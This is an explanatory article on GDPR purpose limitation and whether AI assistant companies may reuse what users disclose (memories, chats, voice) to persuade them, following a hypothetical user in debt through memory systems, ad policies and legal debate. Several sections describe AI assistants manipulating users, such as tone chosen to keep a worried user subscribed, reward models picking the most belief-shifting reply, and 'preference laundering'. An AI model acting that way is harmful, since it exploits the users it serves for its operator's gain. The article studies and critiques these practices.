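# May an AI assistant use what you told it to persuade you? Purpose limitation and persuasive personalization

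## How data given to an assistant can be turned to persuasion

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that bars an organisation from using personal data in a way incompatible with the stated purpose for which it was collected. Persuasive personalization means using data about a person to choose the arguments, tone or timing most likely to change what that person believes or does. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which generate text in response to text. People give these assistants voice samples, long conversations and facts to remember, usually because they want help with something. The company that runs the assistant could use the same material to make the assistant more persuasive to the same person, which raises the question of whether purpose limitation allows it.

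In the European Union, purpose limitation has constitutional rank. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair processing of personal data "for specified purposes", and *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets out that requirement in detail. American law instead proceeds sector by sector and leaves many uses of data to the Federal Trade Commission's general power to protect consumers, as Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation*.

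Marta, a hypothetical user, records a sample of her voice so that the assistant can tell her apart from the rest of her family. Some weeks later, she asks it for help with a budget and mentions that she is in debt and has been sleeping badly. Later, she asks whether she should keep her paid plan.

### From a remark to a reply

Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, explain how assistants remember details such as Marta's remark about her debt without changing the language model. During a conversation, software attaches the earlier messages, or a summary of them, to each new message before the model receives it. That material typically drops out of use when the session ends, although the company may keep the logs. To carry a detail into later sessions, developers keep logs, summaries or separate facts in the assistant's memory,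 a store outside the model, and supply them again when they are relevant.

*Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes one such store in enough detail to trace Marta's remark through it. The system keeps the conversation log only as raw material. Every few sessions, a language model reads the log and writes short statements about the user, which in Marta's case might be "Marta is in debt" and "Marta sleeps badly". If a later conversation bears on the same matter, the model updates the old statement instead of adding another. Once fifty new facts have accumulated, it merges those that are close in meaning and time. This could combine the debt and the bad sleep into a statement that Marta lies awake over money, which she never said. The merged entry keeps a record of its sources, so an engineer can trace where a fact came from, but it doesn't record why Marta shared it.

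What enters the store depends on the extracting model's instructions. The extraction prompt in *DimMem* (2026) covers preferences, habits, values and long-term goals, and has a category named "profile" for what a person is like, usually does or believes. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reproduces instructions for a memory tool called Mem0 that go further. They cover emotional states, life circumstances, and mental health and self-care activities, and require entries "rich with specific details". Both prompts come from research evaluations, so they do not establish what any commercial assistant records. They do show that a few lines of plain English can determine whether Marta's sleep goes into the store.

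When she asks about her paid plan, the software has to select what to send along with the question. The system in *Thinking Ahead* compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text, and fetches the facts whose numbers lie nearest to those of the question. Her debt may well come up, since the question is about a recurring cost. Many commercial assistants appear to do something simpler. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, cite leaked system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as a sign that these products usually insert a fixed set of memories at the start. They write the step as

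p = [M ∥ q],

where M is the set of stored memories, q is the user's question, and the bars mean that the software joins the two into a single text p. The model then draws its reply from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of p.

This formula does not distinguish a memory needed to answer the question from one that isn't. Both are text that can change the wording of the reply. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a question about one area of life, such as health, came with irrelevant memories from another, such as schooling. The median failure rate was 53%. The team had searched for cases likely to provoke the failure, so it should be less common in ordinary use, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

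### Five routes to persuasion

A company can also deliberately use the data to persuade. It can place a profile of the user in the model's input, change the assistant's style, train a system on which replies changed people's minds, select advertisements, or respond to live signals such as the user's tone of voice.

An assistant that has a user's profile in its input can be turned to persuasion by adding an instruction to argue for something. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, added to the prompt each participant's rating of a political statement from 0 to 100 and their explanation of that rating, then told the model to change the participant's mind. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, supplied demographic details and values instead. Their assistant argued for a particular ranking of three pharmaceutical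 stocks and fitted its framing and emphasis to the participant, while the recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same. A profile can also be a long string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen describe user modelling, in which a second model compresses a person's behaviour into such a string, and note that it can be difficult to find out which characteristics the string captures.

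An assistant can change its style without changing its argument. Rahman and colleagues varied style separately in the same experiment. Half of their 240 participants used an assistant that matched its writing style to their personality profile, and half of each group also received the tailored argument. Earlier work had shown that prompts can control style features such as reply length, punctuation, tone and hedging. In a memory file, a note that Marta likes short answers would look much like a note that she responds well to reassurance.

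Training on outcomes, by contrast, starts with other people's conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to train a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. It predicted how far each reply would move the user's belief, given the dialogue so far. At each turn the assistant produced at least twelve candidates, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted change. A personalized version also received the participant's attitudes and nine demographic and political details. The researchers measured belief with questions before and after the conversation. A company would not have to ask, because its records of renewals and cancellations already show which conversations ended in a sale. Marta's conversations could be used to train such a model, and deleting her stored memories afterwards would not undo the training.

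A company may use the data to choose which ads appear beside a reply without changing the reply itself. Sampson and Bogen compare user modelling to targeted advertising systems, which have been scrutinized for using characteristics such as race, gender and health, directly or through proxies. They also point to an Amazon tool that lets shoppers describe an interest in their own words and then keeps searching for matching products. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which advertisers matched the message to a personality inferred from data. In advertising, a third party gains from the persuasion, but it need not receive any of Marta's data because the company can do the matching itself.

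The fifth route is the user's voice, and it may leave nothing in storage. Speech carries emotion, age and pace as well as words, and a model that takes in audio directly can respond to these cues immediately. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *ParaBridge* that current models often recognise such cues without acting on them. Qwen3-Omni-thinking scored 52.8% on recognition tasks, but on questions that call for more caution with a child, it adjusted its answer to a child's voice only 6.1% of the time. A short written reminder to attend to vocal cues raised its average on a wider set of safety tasks from 14.6% to 29.0%. Training it to respond to the cues without the reminder raised that average to 40.3%.

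An assistant's replies can also depend on the emotion in a user's voice. *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of role-playing in spoken dialogue, synthesised the same utterances in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices and found that the model's safety score varied by 4.5 points with the voice alone. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and Shimizu, 2026) presents a voice assistant that estimates how pleasant and how intense the speaker's emotion is, and adjusts both its words and its delivery accordingly. *TASTE2* (2026) gives a humane reason for doing this, which is that a user who sounds distressed needs different words as well as a gentler tone. Wang's and Dindar's teams wanted safer or kinder replies, not sales. But an operator can use the same techniques to make an assistant respond to distress with an offer.

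### Informing, persuading and manipulating

The assistant could now use Marta's data in three ways, which later sections treat separately. It could give her shorter answers because she likes them. When she asks about her paid plan, it could answer in a reassuring tone that the company chose in order to keep her subscribed. It could also show her an advertiser's loan offer tailored to her worries about money and sleep.

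Informing someone means giving them relevant facts and letting them draw their own conclusion, while persuading them means trying to lead them to a particular one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, has openly stated goals, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a type of manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion, which removes options by force, and nudging, which rearranges how options appear, are separate categories.

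On this account, manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails or happens to leave them better off. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, and distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs when the influence succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. *Responsible Personalisation*, a 2026 study of robots that adapt to their users, draws the line slightly differently. It holds that influence may be acceptable if it furthers what the user is trying to achieve, happens openly and lets a user who understands it say no, but that it becomes manipulation when the designer's objectives displace the user's considered interests. Researchers still dispute the boundary, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges.

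Even if every sentence in the reassuring reply is true, it fails the test in *Responsible Personalisation*, because Marta does not know that the company chose the tone to serve its own goal of increasing renewals. Under the DeepMind definition, one would also have to ask whether the tone gets around her reasoning or merely accompanies a fair account of the plan, and a transcript may not settle that. The loan offer could pass or fail, depending on when it appears. A clearly labelled advertisement with honest terms leaves her free to judge it, but holding the same advertisement back until her voice sounds exhausted relies on her judging it badly.

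An assistant can use one stored sentence, "Marta is in debt", in different ways. To inform her, it could work out what share of her monthly surplus the subscription takes. To persuade her to keep the subscription, it could argue, with figures, that the plan's budgeting tools will save her more than they cost. It could also suggest, without evidence, that people who cancel tend to lose control of their debts. The memory is the same in each case, but the assistant's instructions or training objective differ. Some assistants let users inspect their list of memories, but Marta would not find those instructions or that objective in the list.

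Over many conversations, an assistant can also change what a user wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's preferences in a commercially useful direction and then appears only to serve them. This can happen without anyone planning it. If Marta renews after a soothing reply and the system records that she prefers soothing replies, that record reflects the system's influence as much as her taste.

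### The legal vocabulary

A rule about what a company may store would not separate these uses, since the stored fact can be the same in every case. Purpose limitation applies to use. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data "for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not further process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The article makes exceptions for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. It also requires the company to demonstrate compliance. Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that the rules of Article 5, including purpose limitation, still apply after a person has consented to a use.

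Article 4 of the regulation defines these terms. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing includes collecting, storing, retrieving and using that data, so every step Marta's remark went through counts. The controller is the body that decides why and how personal data is used, here usually the company that runs the assistant. Profiling is automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as health, economic situation, interests or behaviour. A note that Marta is in debt is personal data, and software profiles her when it infers from that note how she will respond to a loan offer.

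Every use also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, necessity for a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights do not override. The same article contains the compatibility test, which a controller uses to assess whether a new use is close enough to the original purpose. Article 9 gives stricter protection to special category data, prohibiting its processing unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. This category includes data on health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. It does not include debt, but it may include Marta's bad sleep if that reveals something about her health. Her voice sample needs separate consideration.

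The legal limit on reusing data is separate from the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. An assistant could argue honestly for the paid plan using facts that Marta disclosed only to get help with a budget. It could also manipulate her using only the question she has just typed.

Some of these terms are under negotiation. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

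## What current assistants keep about users and what their terms allow

ChatGPT now compiles much of its memory of a user in the background. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, the software took notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 the company added a process that combines past conversations into one picture of the user, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature around that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the rebuilt version, gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore, which the software updates after the trip to say that the user went. The assistant could therefore bring up Marta's debt months later, even if she never asked it to remember the debt.

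According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on more than conversations. Depending on the plan and region, it can also use saved memories, standing instructions the user has written, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If Marta connected her email, the assistant could find a reminder from her bank about the debt before she mentioned it.

Whether ChatGPT's memory is on by default has depended on where the user lives. In June 2025 OpenAI gave free users a lighter version of it that covered recent chats. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that this version was on by default in most of the world, but free users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and Switzerland had to switch it on. TechRadar's *Free ChatGPT users can finally stop re-explaining themselves in every session* described the same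 split. The split may not apply to the rebuilt version. On its current help page, OpenAI gives a default only for healthcare and other regulated workspaces, where the improved memory starts switched off.

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored and correct it. They may also see a list of sources under a reply, such as an old chat or an email. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the list may not show every factor behind a reply.

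Deleting a fact takes more work, because copies of it may be stored in several places. A saved memory of Marta's debt can survive after she deletes the chat in which she mentioned it, and the chat remains if she deletes only the memory. OpenAI tells users to delete both, along with any copies in files, archived chats and connected apps. It may then keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes the fact less likely to come up but doesn't delete the source. Switching memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and if Marta switches it on again, the software may create new memories from them.

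### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Outsiders can examine these stores because the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested such copies and donated them to research. The files record each time ChatGPT wrote to its list of saved memories. The researchers found 2,050 entries from 65 of the participants and traced each one to the message that triggered it.

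Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a request to remember something. The system created the other 96% unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently. They would have had to miss a great many for most entries to have been requested.

The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the entries by the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of the entries and special category data in 7%. Of the participants, 54% had at least one entry with special category data, and 35% had health information stored. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asked.

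The 28% figure probably understates the share of stored entries that the GDPR covers. Even a note in Marta's account that she likes short answers is personal data, because it relates to her. GPT-4o classified the entries by their content, so the 28% is better read as the share with a recognisable personal detail, such as a name or an economic circumstance.

Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. The researchers used seven categories, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs, from research on how people understand one another's minds. Their example is a note that a user has a "fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Such a note could help an assistant give tactful advice, but it could also help someone sell a coaching course. Most entries in this group may be less intimate, since "desires" includes ordinary preferences and goals.

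The sample is small and unusual. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and each had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations over at least 90 days. Almost three-quarters were men, and nearly all lived in Europe or the United States. When two of the researchers classified 100 English entries by hand for personal and special category data, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time on average, so the reported shares of such data are approximate. The entries also come from the older list of saved memories, so they are not evidence of what the background process now infers from whole histories.

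In the same study, ChatGPT made an entry for about one message in eleven, counting only conversations that produced memories. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate this behavior, with moderate success, and their results suggest that storing something from every message would have revealed more sensitive information. They also trained models to reword a question before the user sends it, and more than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user.

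### Gemini, Claude, Alexa and Meta AI

In August 2025 Google let Gemini draw on past chats and turned the feature on by default, starting in selected countries. In January 2026 it added Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and searches. Google left this feature off until the user chose to connect an account, and offered it first to paying subscribers in the United States.

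Anthropic extended Claude's memory to individual subscribers in October 2025. Subscribers could read and edit the summary Claude worked from, keep a separate memory for each project, and open an incognito chat that added nothing to memory. In February 2026 the company announced that Claude would carry no advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. This commitment rules out persuasion on behalf of advertisers, but it doesn't cover how Anthropic might promote its own subscriptions.

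Amazon's Alexa records voice commands in the home. Owners of some Echo speakers could process these commands on the device until March 2025, when Amazon withdrew that option, and all recordings now go to its servers. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save the recordings, but they then lose Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking and has led to a lawsuit. Alexa+, a newer version that uses large language models, can also retain facts people tell it, such as a relative's diet, and use documents and emails they send it.

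In January 2025, Meta AI began storing details from users' private chats with it in the United States and Canada. Users could delete these memories. Meta also let the assistant draw on information from their Facebook and Instagram accounts, including details that had never come up in a chat.

### The purposes OpenAI names

In the version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) dated 24 August, the company sets out its purposes in a table, with the data and the legal ground for each. The purposes are:

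- providing the service
- personalizing it
- showing advertisements and measuring their effect
- improving the models
- communicating with users and promoting OpenAI's services
- finding a user's contacts
- preventing misuse
- meeting legal obligations and protecting people's rights and safety

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 4 June, treats memory as part of personalization. Its examples include using details from past conversations to make replies more consistent, following an instruction such as "I like concise answers", and suggesting topics. OpenAI bases this personalization partly on its contract with the user and partly on its legitimate interest in offering "a better user experience".

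OpenAI neither lists persuasion as a purpose nor rules it out, which isn't evidence either way about whether it uses conversations to persuade.

The table is relevant to Marta's question about her paid plan. OpenAI lists account information, usage data and device information, among other things, as data it uses to communicate with users and promote its services. That list does not include "User Content", the category that covers prompts and uploaded files, so a message that used Marta's debt to keep her subscribed would not fit the promotion purpose as OpenAI describes it. OpenAI does list User Content for personalization. To justify the reassuring reply under its policy, it would have to argue that it was improving Marta's experience, even though the aim was to get her to renew.

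The policy doesn't apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so someone using a shop's assistant that runs on an OpenAI model would have to look at the shop's own terms.

### Advertising in ChatGPT in Europe

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, announced that they would reach 31 European countries the following week. The ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on Plus, Pro or the business and education plans. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to under-18s. If Marta's paid plan is Plus, cancelling it could mean seeing ads.

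OpenAI added advertising to its European policy only that August. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* traces the change to the June version, but that version lists no advertising purpose. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, found none there or in two earlier versions. Many of the past chats that could now help select ads were therefore written when the policy did not mention advertising.

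The policy and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, together describe four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What determines the ads | Legal ground OpenAI names | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free or Go, personalized ads | Current chat; past chats and memory; ads the user viewed, hid or clicked; information from advertisers, such as purchases | Consent | Wider use of personal data |
| Free or Go, generic ads | Current chat; location; time of day; device type | Legitimate interests | Ads remain |
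| Free without ads | No ads | None needed for ads | Fewer messages; some tools unavailable, such as image generation |
| Plus or Pro | No ads | None needed for ads | A higher subscription price |

The personalized ads in the first row were not yet available in most of Europe in autumn 2026. PPC Land reported that OpenAI had emailed European users on 15 August to say that ads would not be personalized at first and that it would ask each user before changing that. OpenAI states on its help page that personalized ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, but does not mention the United Kingdom, where ads started in June.

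A user who refuses consent still sees ads, and the current chat still helps to select them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that press reports that ChatGPT doesn't use chat histories for ads are right only about generic ads. Even with generic ads, a single conversation can reveal a great deal. If Marta asks for help with her budget and explains that she is in debt, the system can use that to select the ad below its reply without any memory of earlier chats.

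OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, such as personal health, mental health and politics. Marta's bad sleep might qualify, but debt isn't among the examples. In August, PPC Land quoted the rule as covering "sensitive or regulated topics", but OpenAI has since dropped "or regulated". Financial companies may advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. So the rule doesn't clearly exclude a loan offer under a budgeting chat, although OpenAI may treat a particular conversation about debt as sensitive. The rule also concerns where an ad appears, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether an earlier chat about health could influence an ad next to a chat about something else if the user has agreed to personalized ads.

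#### How the memory and ad controls interact

Memory and advertising have separate settings, and a user who wants one without the other has to know about both. Within the ad controls, "Personalize ads" determines whether the system may use information from beyond the current chat to choose ads. A second switch, "Past chats and memory", determines whether that information may include stored conversations and memories. Where both switches are available, Marta could keep memory on for better answers without letting it influence her ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that the second switch was greyed out for a writer who had turned memory off.

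The separation is less clear when a reply repeats something from memory. Suppose Marta asks about holidays and ChatGPT, drawing on its memory of her debt, suggests a cheap one. The debt is now part of the current chat. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" among the signals available when ad personalization is on, which suggests that generic ads shouldn't use them. But in its policy, it refers only to the "context of the current chat" and doesn't distinguish what the user wrote from what the assistant added.

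Clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But if Marta uses "Ask ChatGPT" to ask about an ad, ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in later chats. Deleting her ad data clears her ad history and the topics linked to it, but not her chats. OpenAI does not say whether telling ChatGPT not to mention something again also stops it from being used to select ads.

ChatGPT users on the Free plan can remove ads by accepting lower usage limits. When they reach a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid plan or a return to ads. Go subscribers can avoid ads only by upgrading to Plus or Pro, or by switching to the Free plan and accepting the same lower limits. Clara Westbrook, a data privacy lawyer interviewed by Digiday, thought users could feel pressured to pay. Whether consent given under these conditions is legally valid is a separate question.

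#### Whether the ads amount to persuasion

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It runs ads on separate systems, labels them, and by default doesn't show them to the model. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, not chats or memories. If OpenAI keeps to this, an advertiser cannot use the assistant to argue for its product.

OpenAI says its system chooses ads by "expected relevance and outcomes" and ranks competing ads partly by what advertisers bid. Advertisers can also have their campaigns optimized for conversions, meaning purchases or other results they want. In its August announcement, OpenAI offered marketers a way to reach people "while they are actively exploring, comparing, and making decisions". This comes close to persuasive personalization, since the system uses what a person has just written to choose an offer and when to show it. However, users can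 still recognise the ads as advertising, and OpenAI doesn't describe tailoring an ad's wording to a person's weaknesses.

### Meta's use of AI conversations for ads

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI, spoken or typed, to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. It did not ask for their consent. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at launch. Elsewhere, people could adjust their ad preferences, but they could not opt out entirely while using Meta AI.

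Meta excluded these topics from ad selection: religious and philosophical beliefs, political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin and trade union membership. The list resembles the GDPR's special categories and, like them, omits debt. If Marta lived in the United States and told Meta AI about her budget, that conversation could affect the ads in her Instagram feed. Those ads would appear away from the chat, so she would have less reason to connect the two than a ChatGPT user who sees an ad directly under a reply.

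### Trackers on chatbot sites

Information about a chat can also reach advertising companies through trackers, which are pieces of code from other firms that record what visitors do on a website or in an app. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by a team mostly from IMDEA Networks, a Madrid research institute. In May 2026, the team tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Le Chat from Spain, using prompts modelled on a person asking about a medical condition. All nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on conversation links, automatically generated titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that could single out the user.

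Refusing cookies still left 80.8% of the third-party services active. In one case, pages where users had shared a Grok conversation sent a screenshot to TikTok. Spain's data protection authority has asked for an EU-level review.

Some of this may be accidental. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a separate study, traced many leaks to code that routinely collects web page titles. Chatbot sites often use a summary of the conversation as the page title. If Marta's budget chat became a page called "Getting out of debt", an ordinary analytics tool could send those words to another company without anyone having decided to share them. The study also found sites that leaked complete prompts, and a substantial number that leaked users' registration email addresses, which could connect the topic to a name.

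Neither result shows that a tracking company used a conversation to target anyone. The IMDEA team ran each configuration only once, after pilot runs gave consistent results, and a single researcher classified the domains. The team also counted Google's advertising services as third parties on Google's own assistant, so the finding that every service contacts a tracker is weaker for Gemini than for Claude. When the institute published earlier results in spring 2026, the blogger ndurner objected in *LeakyLM* that the presentation was more dramatic than the evidence. A link to a private chat reveals little if an outsider cannot open it, and in ndurner's view only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity had sent links that could expose the content. The researchers had conceded that they did not yet have evidence of trackers reading conversations.

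Users can do little about this channel. Aniketh Girish, one of the researchers, said in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* that nothing in the interface would reveal the transfers to users. ChatGPT's memory settings control what the assistant can recall, and its ad settings control what OpenAI's own system may use to choose an ad, but neither applies to a title that has already reached another company.

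## Four answers to whether the data may be used this way

There are four positions on whether a company may persuade Marta using what she tells her assistant. Most of the people who defend them were writing about AI training, targeted advertising or personal data in general, so their arguments have to be extended to cover assistants. Several support parts of more than one position.

### Persuasion as part of the service

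Suppose Marta asks her assistant to help her stop smoking and tells it to be strict, because she wants it to persuade her. A reminder that she was out of breath on the stairs last month may move her more than a general warning about lung disease, but the assistant can remind her only by using what she told it. On this view, Marta chose a service that tailors its replies to her, and that includes persuading her toward her own goals. If the assistant had to ask permission each time it tried to persuade her, it would be worse at the job she gave it.

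Some of the best examples come from critics of AI memory. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) imagine an assistant that reminds a user who has been skipping the gym that they felt worse the last time they stopped for three weeks. They also imagine a financial adviser that recalls the user's regret about impulsive purchases the previous January and suggests going back to a budgeting rule. Both reminders use old conversations to change what someone does, and both could be very welcome.

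Industry comes closest to this position when it asks regulators to read purpose limitation flexibly. In *GDPR & AI*, a paper arguing for looser readings of several GDPR rules, Google Germany argues that personal agents and individualized tutors will need to keep learning from personal data to be effective and meet consumer expectations. Google sent the paper to the German finance ministry in March 2025, according to its entry in the German lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). It objects to a narrow reading of "specified purpose" on the grounds that users choose a general-purpose model's purpose after the company has trained it. It therefore wants building such a model to count as a legitimate purpose in itself.

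The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has accepted some of this. The National Law Review (2025) reported that it applies purpose limitation flexibly to general-purpose systems when a developer cannot define every future use at the training stage. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, or CIPL (2025), has asked for similar flexibility about data minimisation, the related rule that a company may use only the data it needs.

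These requests all concern how companies build models, but Marta's data comes in once the assistant is already in use, and at that point even sympathetic groups accept the ordinary rule. The Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the Purpose Limitation in the Generative AI Lifecycle* (2024) argues that purpose limitation does not suit the training of a general model on text gathered from the web. But it supports applying the rule once an organisation adapts a model and puts it to a known use, where it believes the greatest privacy risks arise. Its example is a shop that adapts a model using its own customers' chat logs. The shop knows what the model is for and deals with its customers directly, so it can easily tell them what the model is for. A company that wants to use Marta's chats to keep her subscribed could tell her just as easily.

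The argument therefore has to rest on what the user wants, and opponents attack that basis. Marta chose to stop smoking, not to renew her plan, and a company can describe almost anything it wants from her as something she wants for herself. Dorri and Zwick draw the line at assistants that exploit vulnerabilities or steer people toward the firm's objectives against their own welfare. That would permit the smoking reminder and rule out a reassuring reply meant to stop Marta leaving a plan she cannot afford. Harder cases fall between these two, since the paid plan's budgeting tools may help her. One test of the company's good faith would be whether the assistant argues just as hard for cancelling when her figures favor it.

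Defenders of the service view could answer by letting users set the goals. Dorri and Zwick suggest that an assistant ask whether to keep a conversation for future suggestions, organize its memories around projects such as a career change or a health problem, and check from time to time whether those goals still hold. They expect people to feel less exposed when an assistant's memory serves their own goals, but offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

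### Persuasion as a separate purpose

Data protection authorities have a practical reason for keeping purposes apart. *Generative AI second call for evidence*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that a developer who combines several purposes cannot tell whether it is following the other rules, because it cannot assess whether it needs the data, whether the use is lawful, whether it has explained the purpose to people, or whether they would reasonably expect it.

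For Marta's debt, the answers to those questions depend on the purpose. The assistant needs to know about the debt to help with her budget, and she expects it to use the information because that is why she mentioned it. The company doesn't need the debt to promote the paid plan, since it could list the plan's features instead. She would hardly expect it to search her old chats for a worry that might keep her paying, and nobody told her it would. If the company calls both uses "personalization", the reasons that justify using the debt for her budget appear to justify using it for the promotion too.

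Supporters of separation therefore want to require the company to ask Marta, separately and explicitly, whether it may use her past conversations to persuade her to keep her plan. She could refuse and still get help with her budget, or accept persuasion only about smoking. The law firm Shoosmiths backs the regulator on the underlying principle. Its *Response to ICO generative AI consultation* (2024) endorses applying purpose limitation carefully at each stage of an AI system's life to control the indiscriminate reuse of personal data.

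The fullest scholarly defence of purpose limitation is *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), by Biega, a computer scientist, and Finck, a law professor. It examines profiling and personalization and rejects the claim that purpose limitation and data minimisation have become obsolete. In their view, the two principles guard against harms that nobody can yet foresee and keep some balance of power between people and the companies that hold their data.

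They also answer the complaint that personalization needs all the data it can get. In 2008, Krause and Horvitz found that each additional detail about a user improved personalized search less than the one before. In simulations, Biega and others shuffled the search queries and product ratings in user profiles and could still personalize results well. If the same is true of assistants, a company could stop using some of Marta's data for persuasion without making the assistant much less helpful to her. But this evidence comes from search engines and recommendation systems, and a budget assistant may need the very fact that the company has excluded. Biega and Finck also acknowledge that restricting data reduces accuracy more for some users and groups than for others.

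Other scholars think that separating purposes rules out too many valuable uses of data. Biega and Finck quote Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, who want data "reused for different purposes over and over again", and Moerel and Prins, who conclude that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". Biega and Finck themselves count it as beneficial to train software on recordings from voice-operated devices to predict a speaker's health. That reuse may alarm someone who recorded her voice only so that the assistant could tell her apart from her family. A supporter of separate choices would say that the company can ask her permission for the new use.

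The more serious doubt is whether asking achieves anything. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, observes that many people click "I agree" to any statement a website shows them, which undermines consent in practice. An assistant may make this worse, because it can ask in the middle of a helpful conversation, in a tone that suits the user, when she is grateful. If it asked Marta this way, it would already be persuading her while she decided whether to allow persuasion.

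Zuiderveen Borgesius separates rules that empower people, such as consent requirements, from rules that protect them even after they have clicked to consent. He counts purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data at will, among the protective ones. Those who argue that persuasion is a separate purpose can use this point, but it weakens their reliance on the user's choice, because the rule limits how her data is used even after she consents.

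### Persuasion that agreement should not excuse

Richards and Hartzog, two American law professors, would limit what companies may do regardless of what users have agreed to. Their *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes that companies entrusted with people's data should have to act in those people's best interests. A company would break this duty if it designed products or processed data in a way that conflicted with those interests. Lawyers, guardians and company directors already owe similar duties of loyalty. According to The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, the professors treat the relationship between users and these companies as special because people confide in online services more as they would in close friends than in a business.

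The duty would apply when the company invites trust, it controls both the person's data and what the person sees, and the person reveals vulnerabilities believing the company will not use them to do harm. An assistant that offers to help with money and remembers the answers seems to meet all three conditions. The duty would extend only as far as the person's exposure, so the company would not become responsible for all of Marta's finances.

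Loyalty can mean two things in American law. A lawyer must follow a client's instructions even when the client is making a mistake. A trustee who looks after an orphaned teenager's money may refuse to buy the teenager a sports car and spend the money on housing instead. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's version, because most people know far less than the company about what happens to their data and have little bargaining power. Under that version, Marta's agreement to receive tailored offers would not settle whether the company may show her a costly loan when she is most worried about money.

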